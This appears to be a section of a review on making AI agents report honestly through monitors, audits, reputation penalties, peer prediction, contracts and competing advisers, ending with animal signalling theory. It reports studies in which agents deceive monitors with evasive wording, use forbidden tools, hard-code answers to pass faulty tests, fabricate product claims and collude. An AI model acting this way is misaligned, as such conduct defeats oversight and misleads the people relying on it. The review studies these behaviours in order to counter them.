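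The charge for displacing other agents was not essential to honesty. Reports were slightly closer to what the agents believed under a simpler rule that only cancelled the selection reward and scored accuracy. The charge mattered more when agents miscalculated their payoffs. When these errors were moderate, the platform picked the agents that truthful reports would have led it to pick, in the same order, 60 per cent of the time with the charge and 41 per cent without it.

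### Training an agent against a learning monitor

None of these experiments changed the models' weights, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained both the agent and the monitor that audited it. The agent was rewarded for the result of its task, which an evaluator judged without seeing how the agent had reached it. The monitor read the whole record and either accused the agent of a specific deception or reported that it found none. It had to quote evidence for any accusation and explain it. A third model, the verifier, judged whether the monitor was right. The verifier's weights were fixed.

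The monitor earned c for a valid accusation and 0 for correctly finding no deception, and lost c for a mistake. The agent kept its reward for the task but lost λ times the verifier's score when the verifier upheld an accusation. Reinforcement learning adjusted both models, with the monitor learning faster so that it could adapt to new forms of deception.

Li and colleagues prove that deception does not benefit an agent in equilibrium if the expected penalty exceeds the extra reward the agent would get by misleading the evaluator rather than following its best honest behaviour. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and an upheld accusation has a score of 1, any penalty weight λ above 1 is enough. This condition is simpler than the usual one for deterrence because the monitor reads every record, so the agent cannot avoid an audit.

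The second result allows for a verifier that makes mistakes. Without errors, a correct output from the monitor scores at least c more than an incorrect one. If errors shift each expected score by less than c/2, the correct output still scores higher on average, so the monitor still learns to be accurate. The penalties must also be large enough, after allowing for the errors, to outweigh the gains from deception.

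The researchers tested the method on small open models that earlier training had already made deceptive. In a role-playing task, the agent had a hidden goal or had secretly made a mistake, and a user asked about it. In a question-answering task, the agent could use a forbidden tool that supplied the answers. The table compares the method with a version whose monitor did not learn:

| Agent | Role-play deception, fixed monitor | Role-play deception, learning monitor | Forbidden tool use, fixed monitor | Forbidden tool use, learning monitor |
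|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 60% | 6% | 48% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22% | 9% | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 7% | 25% | 0% |

With a fixed monitor, an agent could find wording that the monitor missed, and training then made this wording more common. Some agents invented innocent motives, and others admitted a mistake but described a deliberate act as an accident. A learning monitor could adapt to these changes, even when it had 3 billion parameters and the agent had 8 billion. Agents trained with a learning monitor were also better at the task without cheating. The Qwen3-8B agent answered 47 per cent of the questions correctly without the forbidden tool, compared with 38 per cent under the fixed monitor.

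The zeros in the table refer to the use of a forbidden tool, which breaks a rule but is not itself a false message, so they don't quite measure honest communication. The role-playing task comes closer to measuring what an agent tells somebody who lacks its information. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the answers in that task and agreed with human judges in 93 per cent of a sample of 480.

The experiments on verifier errors fit the theory. A wrong verdict on a valid accusation changes the monitor's score by 2c, so the limit of c/2 corresponds to an error rate of 25 per cent. Four designs with lower error rates kept use of the forbidden tool below half a per cent. Two designs exceeded the limit, one by accepting half of the invalid accusations and the other by rejecting 87 per cent of the valid ones, and the agents in both used the tool almost every time. But these are average error rates, and the proof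 requires the limit to hold for every possible record and accusation. An agent might still find a kind of deception that the verifier consistently fails to recognise.

The monitor loses nothing by reading the record, which is probably the largest gap between this experiment and the problem of costly audits. When the agent is honest, the monitor can earn at most 0, so if reading lowered its payoff and skipping did not, it would do better to skip. The agent could then go back to cheating, and Li and colleagues' training could start to cycle, as learners do in the inspection game. Repeating the training with several different penalties for each record the monitor opens would come close to testing costly audits.

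### Rejected cheats that other agents copied

An audit can also affect agents that only see its result. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The agents were instructed not to write code to fit particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent of them cheated, for instance by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected. Submitting such code amounts to presenting it as a real solution.

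In one experiment, a reviewing model read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The next agent saw the cheat and the reviewer's verdict in a shared record, and 34 per cent of these agents cheated too. In another experiment, 96 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record. The share fell to 68 per cent when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate.

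The results show that reading about another agent's punishment can be a weak deterrent, at least for this model. These agents had fixed weights, received no penalties themselves and paid nothing for audits, so the results do not show that punishment fails to teach a learning agent. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Part of the effect may have come from the agents learning how to cheat from the record. Honest code could not pass the faulty test, and the teammate's code showed them a way to pass it. Similarly, if a data buyer published the false claims it had caught as a warning to other sellers, those sellers might learn which lies to try. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the cheats from spreading.

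## Reputation, peer comparison, contracts and rival senders in place of audits

The party relying on a claim sometimes can't check it, or can't afford to. An online marketplace, for example, can't test every jacket that a merchant calls waterproof, but it can look for indirect signs of lying, such as buyer complaints or disagreement between independent reports. It can also change what the merchant gains from lying, by giving the merchant a share of the results or by consulting rivals with different interests.

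### Penalties based on complaints

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated marketplace from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Language-model merchants wrote product listings. Each merchant saw some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, and could add claims of its own. The researchers measured fabrication as the share of added claims that were untrue.

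Under competitive pressure, merchants told to list only their product's real attributes still reached fabrication rates of 63 to 80 per cent. But the text that created the pressure also undercut that instruction, so the result shows which of two conflicting instructions the models followed. One version of the text called beating competitors the merchant's only objective, and the other told it to "Ignore generic disclaimers". Rewording the honesty instruction helped substantially only when the new wording warned of a loss of reputation, and only with two of the four models.

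The marketplace never learns which claims are true. It sees a complaint rate, D, which apart from random noise is

D = p₁H + p₀(1 − H)

Here H is the harm a merchant does, which grows with its fabrication and with the number of buyers it reaches. p₁ is the chance that a misled buyer complains, and p₀ is the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake, 5 per cent in the main setting. After each round the marketplace lowers the merchant's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

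P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

The tolerance τ is 7.5 per cent, so an honest merchant that receives only mistaken complaints loses nothing. The constant c sets the overall severity of the penalty. The slope λ is about 3.6, so the penalty for the same excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large for a five-star merchant as for one with no reputation. Yang and colleagues added the slope because buyers scrutinise a trusted seller less and so complain less when it misleads them. Reputation recovers slowly on its own, and merchants with a low reputation sell less.

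This rule gave the best results of the seven policies compared, counting both misled buyers and sales that honest merchants lost. Honest merchants kept all their sales under it, compared with 89 to 96 per cent under the five other policies that imposed a penalty.

The tolerance lets highly rated sellers do more harm without penalty, because fewer of the buyers they mislead complain. The slope can't correct this, because it multiplies only the complaints above τ. Suppose 60 per cent of misled buyers complain about a seller with no reputation. That seller can then do harm of up to 0.025/(0.60 − 0.05), or about 5 per cent, without penalty. A slope of 3.6 implies that only 13 per cent complain about a five-star seller, which can therefore do harm of about 31 per cent without penalty. Yang and colleagues put the harm from a perfectly calculating liar at only about 2 per cent, but their formula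 appears to leave out this fall in complaints.

The rule still needs some audits. The marketplace can't learn from complaints alone how much less often buyers complain about trusted sellers, because it doesn't know who was misled. Yang and colleagues assume a figure and leave estimating it from audits to later work. The marketplace also sets the tolerance from the lowest observed complaint rates, which works only if enough sellers are nearly honest.

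### How much the penalty did by itself

In these tests, a merchant whose reputation fell also received a short note, which the researchers call a reflection step. The note said that the merchant's reputation and sales had fallen because of something it had changed, and that it should reverse the change. A version with memory kept reminding the merchant not to make the change again.

To separate the note from the penalty, the researchers compared four groups of merchants. In two of them lying was free, because reputation stayed high whatever buyers said:

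| Complaints lower reputation | Added note | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Starting point |
| No | Neutral, about layout and wording | Almost none |
| Yes | Neutral, about layout and wording | Almost none |
| Yes | "Reverse that specific change" | 17 to 62 points lower |

The last figure is for the version with memory. Merchants in the third group kept fabricating even though they could see their reputation and sales fall, so they learned almost nothing from the penalty alone. Without memory, merchants given the "reverse" note became honest while their reputation was falling and fabricated again once it recovered, much like sellers in the inspection game do when audits become rare.

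Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest and were not just following an instruction. No group received the "reverse" note without the penalty, so the comparison doesn't establish this. The note doesn't mention honesty, but it gives both the cause of the loss and the remedy. Merchants who said they were removing a claim because it had hurt their sales may have been repeating the note. A fifth group, told falsely that its reputation had fallen, would show whether the note works without a real loss.

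The penalty determined which merchants received the note, so the marketplace could correct dishonest merchants without sending it to honest ones. But the experiment provides little evidence about agents that learn from payoffs alone, because the models' weights never changed and the experimenters wrote the lesson themselves.

### Broken agreements that everyone can see

Complaints are an unreliable sign of lying, but everyone can see some breaches without an audit. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that made non-binding agreements about their next moves in a seven-player war game. All players moved at the same time and in the open, so an agent found out immediately whether its partner had kept its word, though a broken promise was not necessarily a lie.

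Agents that broke agreements whenever it looked profitable won two or three times as often as agents that always kept them. Loyal agents were then given a way to retaliate. After a breach, these "sanctioning agents" spent the rest of the game choosing moves that maximised their own chance of winning minus the offender's. When most of the players were sanctioning agents, the agents that broke agreements won less often than the sanctioning agents.

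Next, the researchers tuned a breaker that kept every agreement until the immediate gain from a breach was large enough and its opponents were too weak to retaliate. Playing against six sanctioning agents, the best version kept at least 99.7 per cent of its agreements but still won 1.0 to 1.7 per cent more often than its opponents, depending on the negotiation rules. Under one set of rules, it first broke an agreement on turn 82 on average, in games of about 101 turns. Like the betrayers in Han and colleagues' repeated games, it waited until it had little future cooperation left to lose.

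This tuning changed only the thresholds for gain and for weakness, while the networks that chose the moves stayed fixed. Retaliation also leaves the agent that carries it out worse off, so sanctioning agents that kept learning might stop punishing. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium. Free detection therefore solves only part of the problem, because some agent must still be willing to punish at a loss to itself.

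### Scoring reports against one another

A buyer that can't check a report may still be able to get a second one. Suppose two inspectors examine the same datasets, half of which are good. Each inspector judges 90 per cent of the datasets correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If both are honest, their reports match 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

Rewarding agents whenever their reports match doesn't ensure honesty, because they can match every time by always saying "good". *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to an earlier method that rewards two language models for agreeing.

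Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays an agent for a report that helps to predict somebody else's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, the predictor, estimates the probability of the second agent's report before and after seeing the first agent's. The first agent earns the difference between the logarithms:

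log P(second report | first report) − log P(second report)

In the inspectors' case, with logarithms to base 2, a match earns 0.71 and a mismatch −1.47 if the predictor expects honest reports. The average score depends on whether the predictor has noticed what the inspectors are doing:

| Inspectors' behaviour | Predictor expects honesty | Predictor knows their habits |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.32 | 0.32 |
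| One honest, one says the opposite | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| Both say the opposite | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Both always say "good" | 0.71 | 0 |

While the predictor assumes honest reports, an inspector who lies alone does badly, but two who agree to say "good" every time earn more than twice what they would by being honest. Neither would leave this pact, since reporting "bad" would earn −1.47. Once the predictor learns that the answer is always "good", the reports no longer improve its predictions and the pact earns nothing.

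Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no agent does better in any other equilibrium. To deal with the pact, the theorem requires the predictor's probabilities to be correct in equilibrium. It also requires all the agents to start with the same beliefs about how reports are related. A second theorem replaces the shared beliefs with a large and varied group of agents, in which honesty is close to an equilibrium. Neither theorem gives honesty an advantage over a joint agreement to say the opposite, the same swap of meanings that Sobel found in cheap talk.

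In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter language model that earlier training had made deceptive and trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores to answers with low ones. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the predictor had only 0.135 billion parameters. In separate tests, models acting as ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. But the training experiment used a fixed set of 120,000 answer pairs, so the model could not learn by trial and error which answers a predictor that assumes honesty will score too highly.

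### Scores that punish empty agreement

Chen and colleagues use a score that is zero if an agent always gives the same answer. Two agents judge the same two batches of items. For each batch, a two-by-two table counts how often both said "good", both said "bad", or they disagreed in either direction. Its determinant is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts. The score is the product of the two batches' determinants.

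If two perfect inspectors judge five good and five bad datasets in each of two batches, each determinant is 5 × 5 = 25, and the payment is their product, 625. If both always say "good", one of the agreement counts is zero, so the payment is zero. But if one inspector reverses every report, both determinants become −25 and the payment is still 625. The payment is therefore the same for truthful reports and consistently reversed ones, even when only one inspector reverses them.

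This may be why the starting point matters so much in Chen and colleagues' method. They prove that learning leads the agents to a truthful equilibrium, but they keep each agent's policy close to one that is truthful to begin with. In their experiments, factual accuracy improved by more than 10 per cent over existing methods. The models had no reason to lie in these experiments, so the result is more about mistakes than dishonesty.

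Two inspectors can also agree to base their reports on something irrelevant. Suppose half the datasets have a file name that begins with a letter from A to M, and the inspectors call exactly those datasets "good". Their reports then match on every dataset, whereas the reports of honest inspectors with 90 per cent accuracy match on only 82 per cent. The colluding pair's average determinant score is about 2.4 times the honest pair's. The guarantee doesn't cover this because it assumes each agent has only its own judgement to report or distort. Language models trained on similar text share many such cues and may also make the same mistakes.

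### A peer who acts as a free audit

The inspectors earn money only from their reports, but in many games an agent also gains when another agent believes its lie. *Truthful Self-Play* (Ohsawa, 2023) applies peer prediction to reinforcement learners that can gain in this way. It compares each agent's message with what the other agents then do.

In Ohsawa's smallest example, two agents try to guess a coin toss. Each sees the coin with probability q, and they exchange messages before guessing. If both guess correctly, each earns c. If only one does, it earns 1 and the other loses 1. If both are wrong, they earn nothing. When c is below 1, an agent that has seen the coin gains 1 − c by misleading a partner that has not.

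The method adds a fine β for a message that the partner's guess contradicts, and the partner receives the fine. A partner that saw the coin guesses correctly and exposes the lie. A partner that didn't see it may believe the lie and guess accordingly, which makes the lie look true. Lying therefore costs β with probability q and gains 1 − c with probability 1 − q, so honesty pays better when

β > (1 − c)(1 − q)/q

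This is the same as the deterrence condition for audits, with q as the audit rate, except that nobody pays for the check. If c is 0.5 and each agent sees the coin 80 per cent of the time, a fine of 0.125 is enough. If each sees it only 20 per cent of the time, the fine must be above 2.

If both agents see the coin and both lie about it, each still guesses correctly from what it saw. Each guess exposes the other agent's lie, so the two fines cancel and both agents earn c, as they would have by telling the truth. But mutual lying doesn't last, because an agent that switches to the truth collects β from its partner and pays no fine. It breaks down only because the agents' guesses reveal what they know. Two dataset sellers that lie to the same buyer need not do anything that reveals what they know, and the buyer's order can't expose them if the buyer knows only what they told it.

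Ohsawa also trained neural networks on larger tasks, with and without the added reward. When three predators with limited vision searched for prey, the average combined loss fell from 1.03 to 0.69, and the messages came to match what the senders' networks had stored internally. With twenty cars at a road junction, the loss fell from 216 to 133. These averages cover only three runs, and in some tasks the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Still, unlike the prompted merchants, these agents learned from their payoffs, and the experiment changed those payoffs without adding an audit.

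### Giving the sender a share of the results

A sender that receives part of the receiver's reward earns less when its advice is bad. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) let the sender ask for a share s of the receiver's reward. In return, the sender offers to give, with probability p, the advice that is best for the receiver, and otherwise the advice that is best for itself. The receiver sees p and s and accepts or rejects the deal.

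Full honesty is best for the sender once the share exceeds

(sender's gain from self-serving advice) / (receiver's loss from it)

The dataset seller earns 4 by passing off a bad item, and the buyer loses 5, so the seller has a reason to be honest, whatever it promised, if it takes on more than 80 per cent of the buyer's gains and losses. The buyer then doesn't need to audit. But because the seller also takes 80 per cent of the gains from good items, the buyer keeps only about 0.6 per item, less than the 1 it would earn by buying everything without checks.

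Sreenivas and Larson tested learning agents on a ten-by-ten grid of apples and diamonds. The receiver moved around the grid and wanted only apples. The sender saw the whole grid, couldn't move, and in the conditions below valued apples and diamonds equally. The sender learned by trial and error which deal to propose, and the receiver learned whether to accept it and whether to follow the advice. These are the average rewards:

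| How much the receiver sees | Receiver, free advice | Receiver, with contracts | Sender, free advice | Sender, with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a tenth of the grid | 33 | 6 | 50 | 69 |
| About half of the grid | 47 | 21 | 32 | 57 |

Contracts made the advice more useful. When the receiver saw little of the grid, it collected 59 apples per episode with contracts and 53 without, and half as many diamonds. But the sender typically charged at least 80 per cent of the receiver's reward, or about 60 per cent when the receiver could see more of the grid. This left the receiver with less than it had earned from free, partly self-serving advice, but more than it earned alone.

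The two agents' combined reward was also lower with contracts at every level of conflict the researchers tested, though some of the differences were tiny. A payment from one agent to the other can't change their total, so something else must have lowered it. Rejected contracts may explain part of the drop, because a receiver that turned one down got no advice in that episode.

If interests conflict too strongly, no share is large enough to produce honesty. In a second test, a professor wanted every student hired and a recruiter wanted only the strong ones. Honesty required a share of 100 per cent, so the professor kept recommending almost half of the weak students.

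The experiment assumed that the sender kept to the stated p and that the receiver paid what it owed. The first assumption matters less when the share is high enough to make honesty profitable. The second is harder to drop, because both sides have to know how much the receiver earned. A data buyer that owes its seller most of the gain has a reason to understate it, so the buyer's honesty needs checking.

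### Advisers with opposing interests

A receiver can also consult several senders that want different things. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, work out when this benefits a user as much as a perfectly loyal adviser would. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs equals the user's payoff, apart from a constant. Suppose a doctor consults several medical models that all prefer effective treatments, but each also favours its sponsor's drugs. If one company's extra sale is always another's lost sale, the favouritism cancels out in the average, leaving the doctor's goal. Dataset sellers that all want larger orders don't meet the condition, because every average of their payoffs also favours larger orders.

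In the simplest version of the theorem, each adviser alone must also be able to tell the user everything that matters for the decision. The advisers commit to their policies, and the user knows these policies and draws the right conclusions from what the advisers say.

The proof uses the fact that, in equilibrium, no adviser gains by switching to full honesty. Such a switch tells the user everything relevant, so the result is the same whichever adviser makes it. Since that result would raise no adviser's payoff, it would not raise any weighted average of their payoffs either. The user's own payoff is one such average, so the user must already be doing as well as it would with the full truth. If the average is only within ε of the user's payoff, the user loses at most 2ε.

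Collina and colleagues also study a user that evaluates all the advisers and then uses only the best one. The guarantee then holds even when no adviser could convey everything. They simulated this version with up to six advisers that calculated their best responses, and the user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts. In most cases, adding a second adviser already brought a significant gain. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the argument to a market with many users.

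One experiment tested whether the main condition is realistic, using 100 variants of a language model with slightly different prompts. It measured how closely a weighted combination of the variants could match a target set of judgements. The best combination's error was about half that of the best single variant for ethical judgements, and less than a third for film ratings. A simple average did worse than the best single variant on films, so the right weights matter. The variants were not competing, so the experiment did not test whether competition makes advisers honest.

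Advisers with opposing interests can still hide the truth if they ignore each other. In one of the paper's examples, a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge earns 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor earns the same as the judge if the judge convicts and nothing otherwise, while the defence lawyer earns the same as the judge only for an acquittal. The two lawyers' payoffs therefore add up to the judge's. If each lawyer plans as though the judge will hear nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls every innocent client innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. The judge then earns 5/3 on average, compared with 2 if the lawyers revealed the full truth.

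### What collusion changes

The theorem covers only what one adviser can gain by acting alone, so it does not protect against collusion. With the payoffs above, the lawyers have nothing to gain by colluding, because together they earn what the judge earns. If the prosecutor's payoffs were three times as large, the lawyers' combined payoff would no longer match the judge's, but the main condition would still hold, because the average can give the prosecutor a third of the weight.

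If both lawyers now stay silent, the judge always convicts. Compared with the full truth, the prosecutor gains 1 per case on average and the defence lawyer loses 2/3. If the prosecutor pays the defence lawyer 0.8 per case for silence, both are better off, but the judge's payoff falls from 2 to 5/3. Without a side payment, no such deal could benefit both lawyers, because any change that raised both their payoffs would also raise the judge's. A marketplace that relies on rivalry therefore has to watch for payments and exchanges of favours between senders, as well as false statements.

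Competing senders don't always reveal more than colluding ones. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) reports that Gentzkow and Kamenica identified conditions under which competing senders reveal at least as much. In their model, each sender can choose from a very rich set of signals, including ones that depend on what the other senders reveal.

Language-model agents can collude in ways that are hard to expose. *Colosseum* (2026) tested groups of agents that had a secret goal of their own in a cooperative task, and gave them several tactics for persuading the others. Presenting a poor choice as helpful advanced the secret goal most consistently. In the conversation logs, colluding agents appeared to succeed by making false claims that were hard to verify.

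## How animal signalling differs

A nestling begging for food is in much the same position as the dataset seller, because it knows how hungry it is and its parent does not. The parent does best by feeding a needy chick and withholding food from a healthy one, but the healthy chick wants it too. If every chick begged as hard as it could, the parent would learn nothing from begging and would do better to ignore it. Yet parents do respond to begging, and many other animals, such as peahens choosing a mate, rely on signals from senders whose interests differ from their own.

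Biologists use the word "honest" differently from philosophers. In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues call signals honest if the receiver can work out the sender's quality from them, even if every sender exaggerates. Such signals are informative but need not be literally true.

### Signals as handicaps

In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed what he later called the handicap principle. He argued that a peacock's train is a reliable sign of quality because it wastes resources that only a strong male can spare. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) recounts that critics objected to a theory in which waste was an advantage, but that most biologists accepted it after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990.

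In Grafen's model, a male's chance of survival is his quality raised to the power of his signal's strength. If a male of quality 0.9 increases his signal from strength 1 to strength 2, his chance of survival falls from 0.9 to 0.81, a loss of one tenth. For a male of quality 0.5, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, a loss of one half. A stronger signal attracts more mates for either male, but the low-quality male's chance of survival falls so much that he does better with a weaker signal. Females can therefore infer a male's quality from the strength of his signal.

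John Maynard Smith put the argument into a simpler form in 1991, in the Sir Philip Sidney game. In the story behind it, told in the University of Maryland's *Sir Philip Sydney Game*, a wounded officer must decide whether to give his last water to a begging soldier. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes the game as one between a parent and its young. A chick that gets food has a fitness of 1. Without food, a needy chick has a fitness of 1 − a and a healthy one 1 − b, where a is larger than b. Begging lowers any chick's fitness by c. The parent has a fitness of 1 if it keeps the food and 1 − d if it gives it away.

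Relatives share genes, so evolution also favours behaviour that helps a relative. In the game, each player's payoff is therefore its own fitness plus k times the other player's, where k is their relatedness, which is one half for a parent and its offspring. Food is then worth a − kd to a needy chick and b − kd to a healthy one. Begging is honest in equilibrium if its cost lies between these two values and the parent wants to feed only needy chicks.

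Suppose food is worth 0.8 to a needy chick and 0.3 to a healthy one, feeding either loses the parent 0.3, and parent and chick have a relatedness of 0.5. Feeding a needy chick gains the parent 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is more than it loses, but feeding a healthy one gains it only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Each chick also bears half the parent's loss through relatedness, so being fed is worth 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 to a needy chick and 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 to a healthy one. If begging reduces a chick's payoff by between 0.15 and 0.65, only needy chicks beg. Unlike in Grafen's model, begging reduces every chick's payoff by the same amount, and it works as a signal because the food is worth less to a healthy chick.

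The honest chicks bear this cost. Quanta Magazine (2013) describes a 1997 finding by Carl Bergstrom and his colleagues that honest signals can cost so much that both sides would be better off if the signal had never evolved. This happens in the example if 70 per cent of chicks are needy. Without the signal, the parent would feed every chick. Honest begging saves it from feeding the healthy 30 per cent, which is worth 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. But even at the lowest cost that keeps it honest, begging costs an average of 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105 per chick, and half of this, about 0.053, counts against the parent. The parent ends up slightly worse off, and the average chick loses 0.15 in total.

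### Cheap signals that are partly honest

Now suppose half of the chicks are needy and a chick loses only 0.05 by begging. If parents fed every chick that begged, healthy chicks would beg too. Begging would then carry no information, and parents would keep the food, because they would gain 0.275 from feeding a random chick but lose 0.3. But if parents never responded, no chick would accept the loss from begging.

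This game has what biologists call a hybrid equilibrium. Needy chicks always beg, healthy chicks beg two thirds of the time, and parents feed one begging chick in three. Of the chicks that beg, 60 per cent are needy, so on average a parent gains exactly as much as it loses by feeding one. A healthy chick gains 0.15 when fed, so being fed one time in three exactly offsets the 0.05 it loses by begging. As in the inspection game, each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. If the loss from begging doubled to 0.1, parents would feed two begging chicks in three, but healthy chicks would beg as often as before.

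Kane and Zollman tested how easily evolution reaches each outcome. They generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which signalling reduced the sender's payoff enough to make full honesty possible. They then used the replicator equation to simulate evolution from 1,000 random starting populations in each version. In almost half of the versions, hardly any populations became honest. Full honesty was more likely when signalling reduced the payoff less, though still enough to deter cheating.

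They then gave the young both a costly signal that could support full honesty and a low-cost one that could support the hybrid equilibrium. In the vast majority of versions, more populations reached partial honesty with the low-cost signal than full honesty with the costly one. The costly signal did better only when both signals had very low costs. In *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, Wagner found a similar pattern in a model where workers use education to signal their ability to employers.

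These simulations show what is likely when payoffs are random, but payoffs in nature may be distributed differently. The simulations also left out mutation and compared only two of the possible explanations for honest signals. A population that reaches partial honesty may not settle into a fixed mix of strategies. When only the strategies in the hybrid equilibrium are present, their shares circle it in a closed loop, as the shares of lying and auditing do under the same equation.

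### What a cheat would pay

Full honesty in the chick example depends on the penalty a healthy chick would incur if it begged. If begging carried no penalty for needy chicks but a penalty of 0.2 for healthy ones, healthy chicks would still stay silent, and no chick would ever incur a penalty.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, prove this for a broad class of games in which a sender can ask for any amount of a resource. Let ẑ be the amount that is best for the receiver to give, and z the amount the sender asks for and gets. The sender's fitness is its benefit from z plus a term for the effects of signalling. If this term has the right shape, the sender's fitness near ẑ is

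B(ẑ) + D − ε(z − ẑ)²

Here B(ẑ) is the benefit from the honest request, D is the effect of signalling on an honest sender's fitness, and ε is a positive number. A sender that asks for some other amount z loses ε(z − ẑ)², so honesty is stable whatever the value of D. Honest signalling can therefore lower the sender's fitness, leave it unchanged or raise it. The researchers show that honest signals can also leave fitness unchanged or raise it when fitness components multiply, as survival and mating success do.

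Models of animal signalling describe the sender's choice as a trade-off. A peacock that puts more into his train has less left for survival, and the signal is honest only if this trade-off is worse for a weak male. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage and Henshaw, 2022) argues that this difference can arise simply because mating success and survival multiply to give fitness. Suppose a male's fitness is what he invests in his signal multiplied by what he invests in survival. A male with 10 units does best by investing 5 in each, and a male with 6 units by investing 3 in each. If the weaker male invested 5 units in his signal to match the stronger one, leaving 1 for survival, his fitness would fall from 9 to 5.

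Trade-offs may also explain why some signals are dishonest. *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2023) gives the example of an edible butterfly that faces the same trade-offs as a poisonous species in producing that species' wing pattern, so nothing prevents the edible species from using it.

Biologists disagree about whether to keep the handicap principle. Számadó, Zachar and Penn want to abandon it. They cite evidence that peacocks' trains and nestlings' begging calls are much less costly than the principle suggests, and that peacocks with longer trains take off faster. Chisausky and colleagues defend a corrected version, in which costly honest signals are one case of a more general model. But both groups agree that the potential cost of deception prevents it, so they disagree more about the name than about the mechanism. Huttegger, Bruner and Zollman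 (2015), in *The Handicap Principle Is an Artifact*, likewise consider the signal's cost only one of several things that prevent deception, and probably not the most important.

Measuring what honest animals give up to signal therefore can't show why they are honest. A researcher has to make some of them cheat and see what happens, or change the payoffs directly. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) took the second approach in a laboratory game with people.

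### Learners that gave without a signal

In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, to train agents on the Sir Philip Sidney game. A beneficiary could send no signal, a weak one costing 0.25 or a strong one costing 0.75, and a donor then chose whether to give it a resource such as water. Each agent's reward was its own chance of survival plus the other agent's chance multiplied by their relatedness. The experiments varied the payoffs and included no audits.

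A beneficiary that got the water survived for certain. Without it, a thirsty beneficiary died, and one that was not thirsty survived with probability V. Each pair played 500 rounds. The agents acted at random for the first 50, after which exploration gradually faded. The researchers ran 1,000 pairs for each setting and tried several learning rates and weights on future rewards. The expected behaviour was most common with a learning rate of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1 on future rewards:

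| Relatedness | V | Cost of giving | Beneficiary never signals | Donor's most common habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 83.3% of runs | always keeps, 97.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 46.1% of runs | always gives, 94.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 82.4% of runs | always gives, 48.2% |

In the third game, another 38.5 per cent of donors alternated between giving and keeping. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi attribute this to the small difference in payoff between the two actions. In the second game, the donor nearly always gave, yet more than half of the beneficiaries ended up with a habit that included some signalling, which lowered their payoff and brought them no benefit.

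Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi liken giving without a signal to the unprompted help that some animals provide, and conclude that the game gives no incentive for honest signalling. They reach this conclusion by comparing the beneficiary's payoffs with and without a signal while holding the donor's action fixed. A costly signal can never raise the beneficiary's payoff in that comparison, because it can help only by changing what the donor does.

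The donors also had nothing useful to learn from a signal. A donor should give to a thirsty partner if the cost of giving is less than the relatedness r, and to any partner if it is less than r(1 − V). Thirst therefore affects the decision only when the cost is between these two values. In the second game, the range was 0.72 to 0.8, but giving cost only 0.1. The cost was also outside the range in the other two games. A beneficiary was also either thirsty in every round of a run or in none, so a signal could not report a change.

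The results show that learners can find a good arrangement without communicating when the right action is always the same. Testing honesty would require a cost of giving within the range and a beneficiary whose thirst changes from round to round.

### Robots that evolved signals

Simulated evolution had already produced signals between robots that could not tell food from poison. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* (Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Dario Floreano and colleagues in which small colonies of robots searched for food in an environment that also contained poison. The task did not particularly encourage communication, but colonies that could exchange visual signals did significantly better than those that could not. In some populations the robots signalled the position of food, which attracted others, and in other populations they signalled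 poison, which drove others away.

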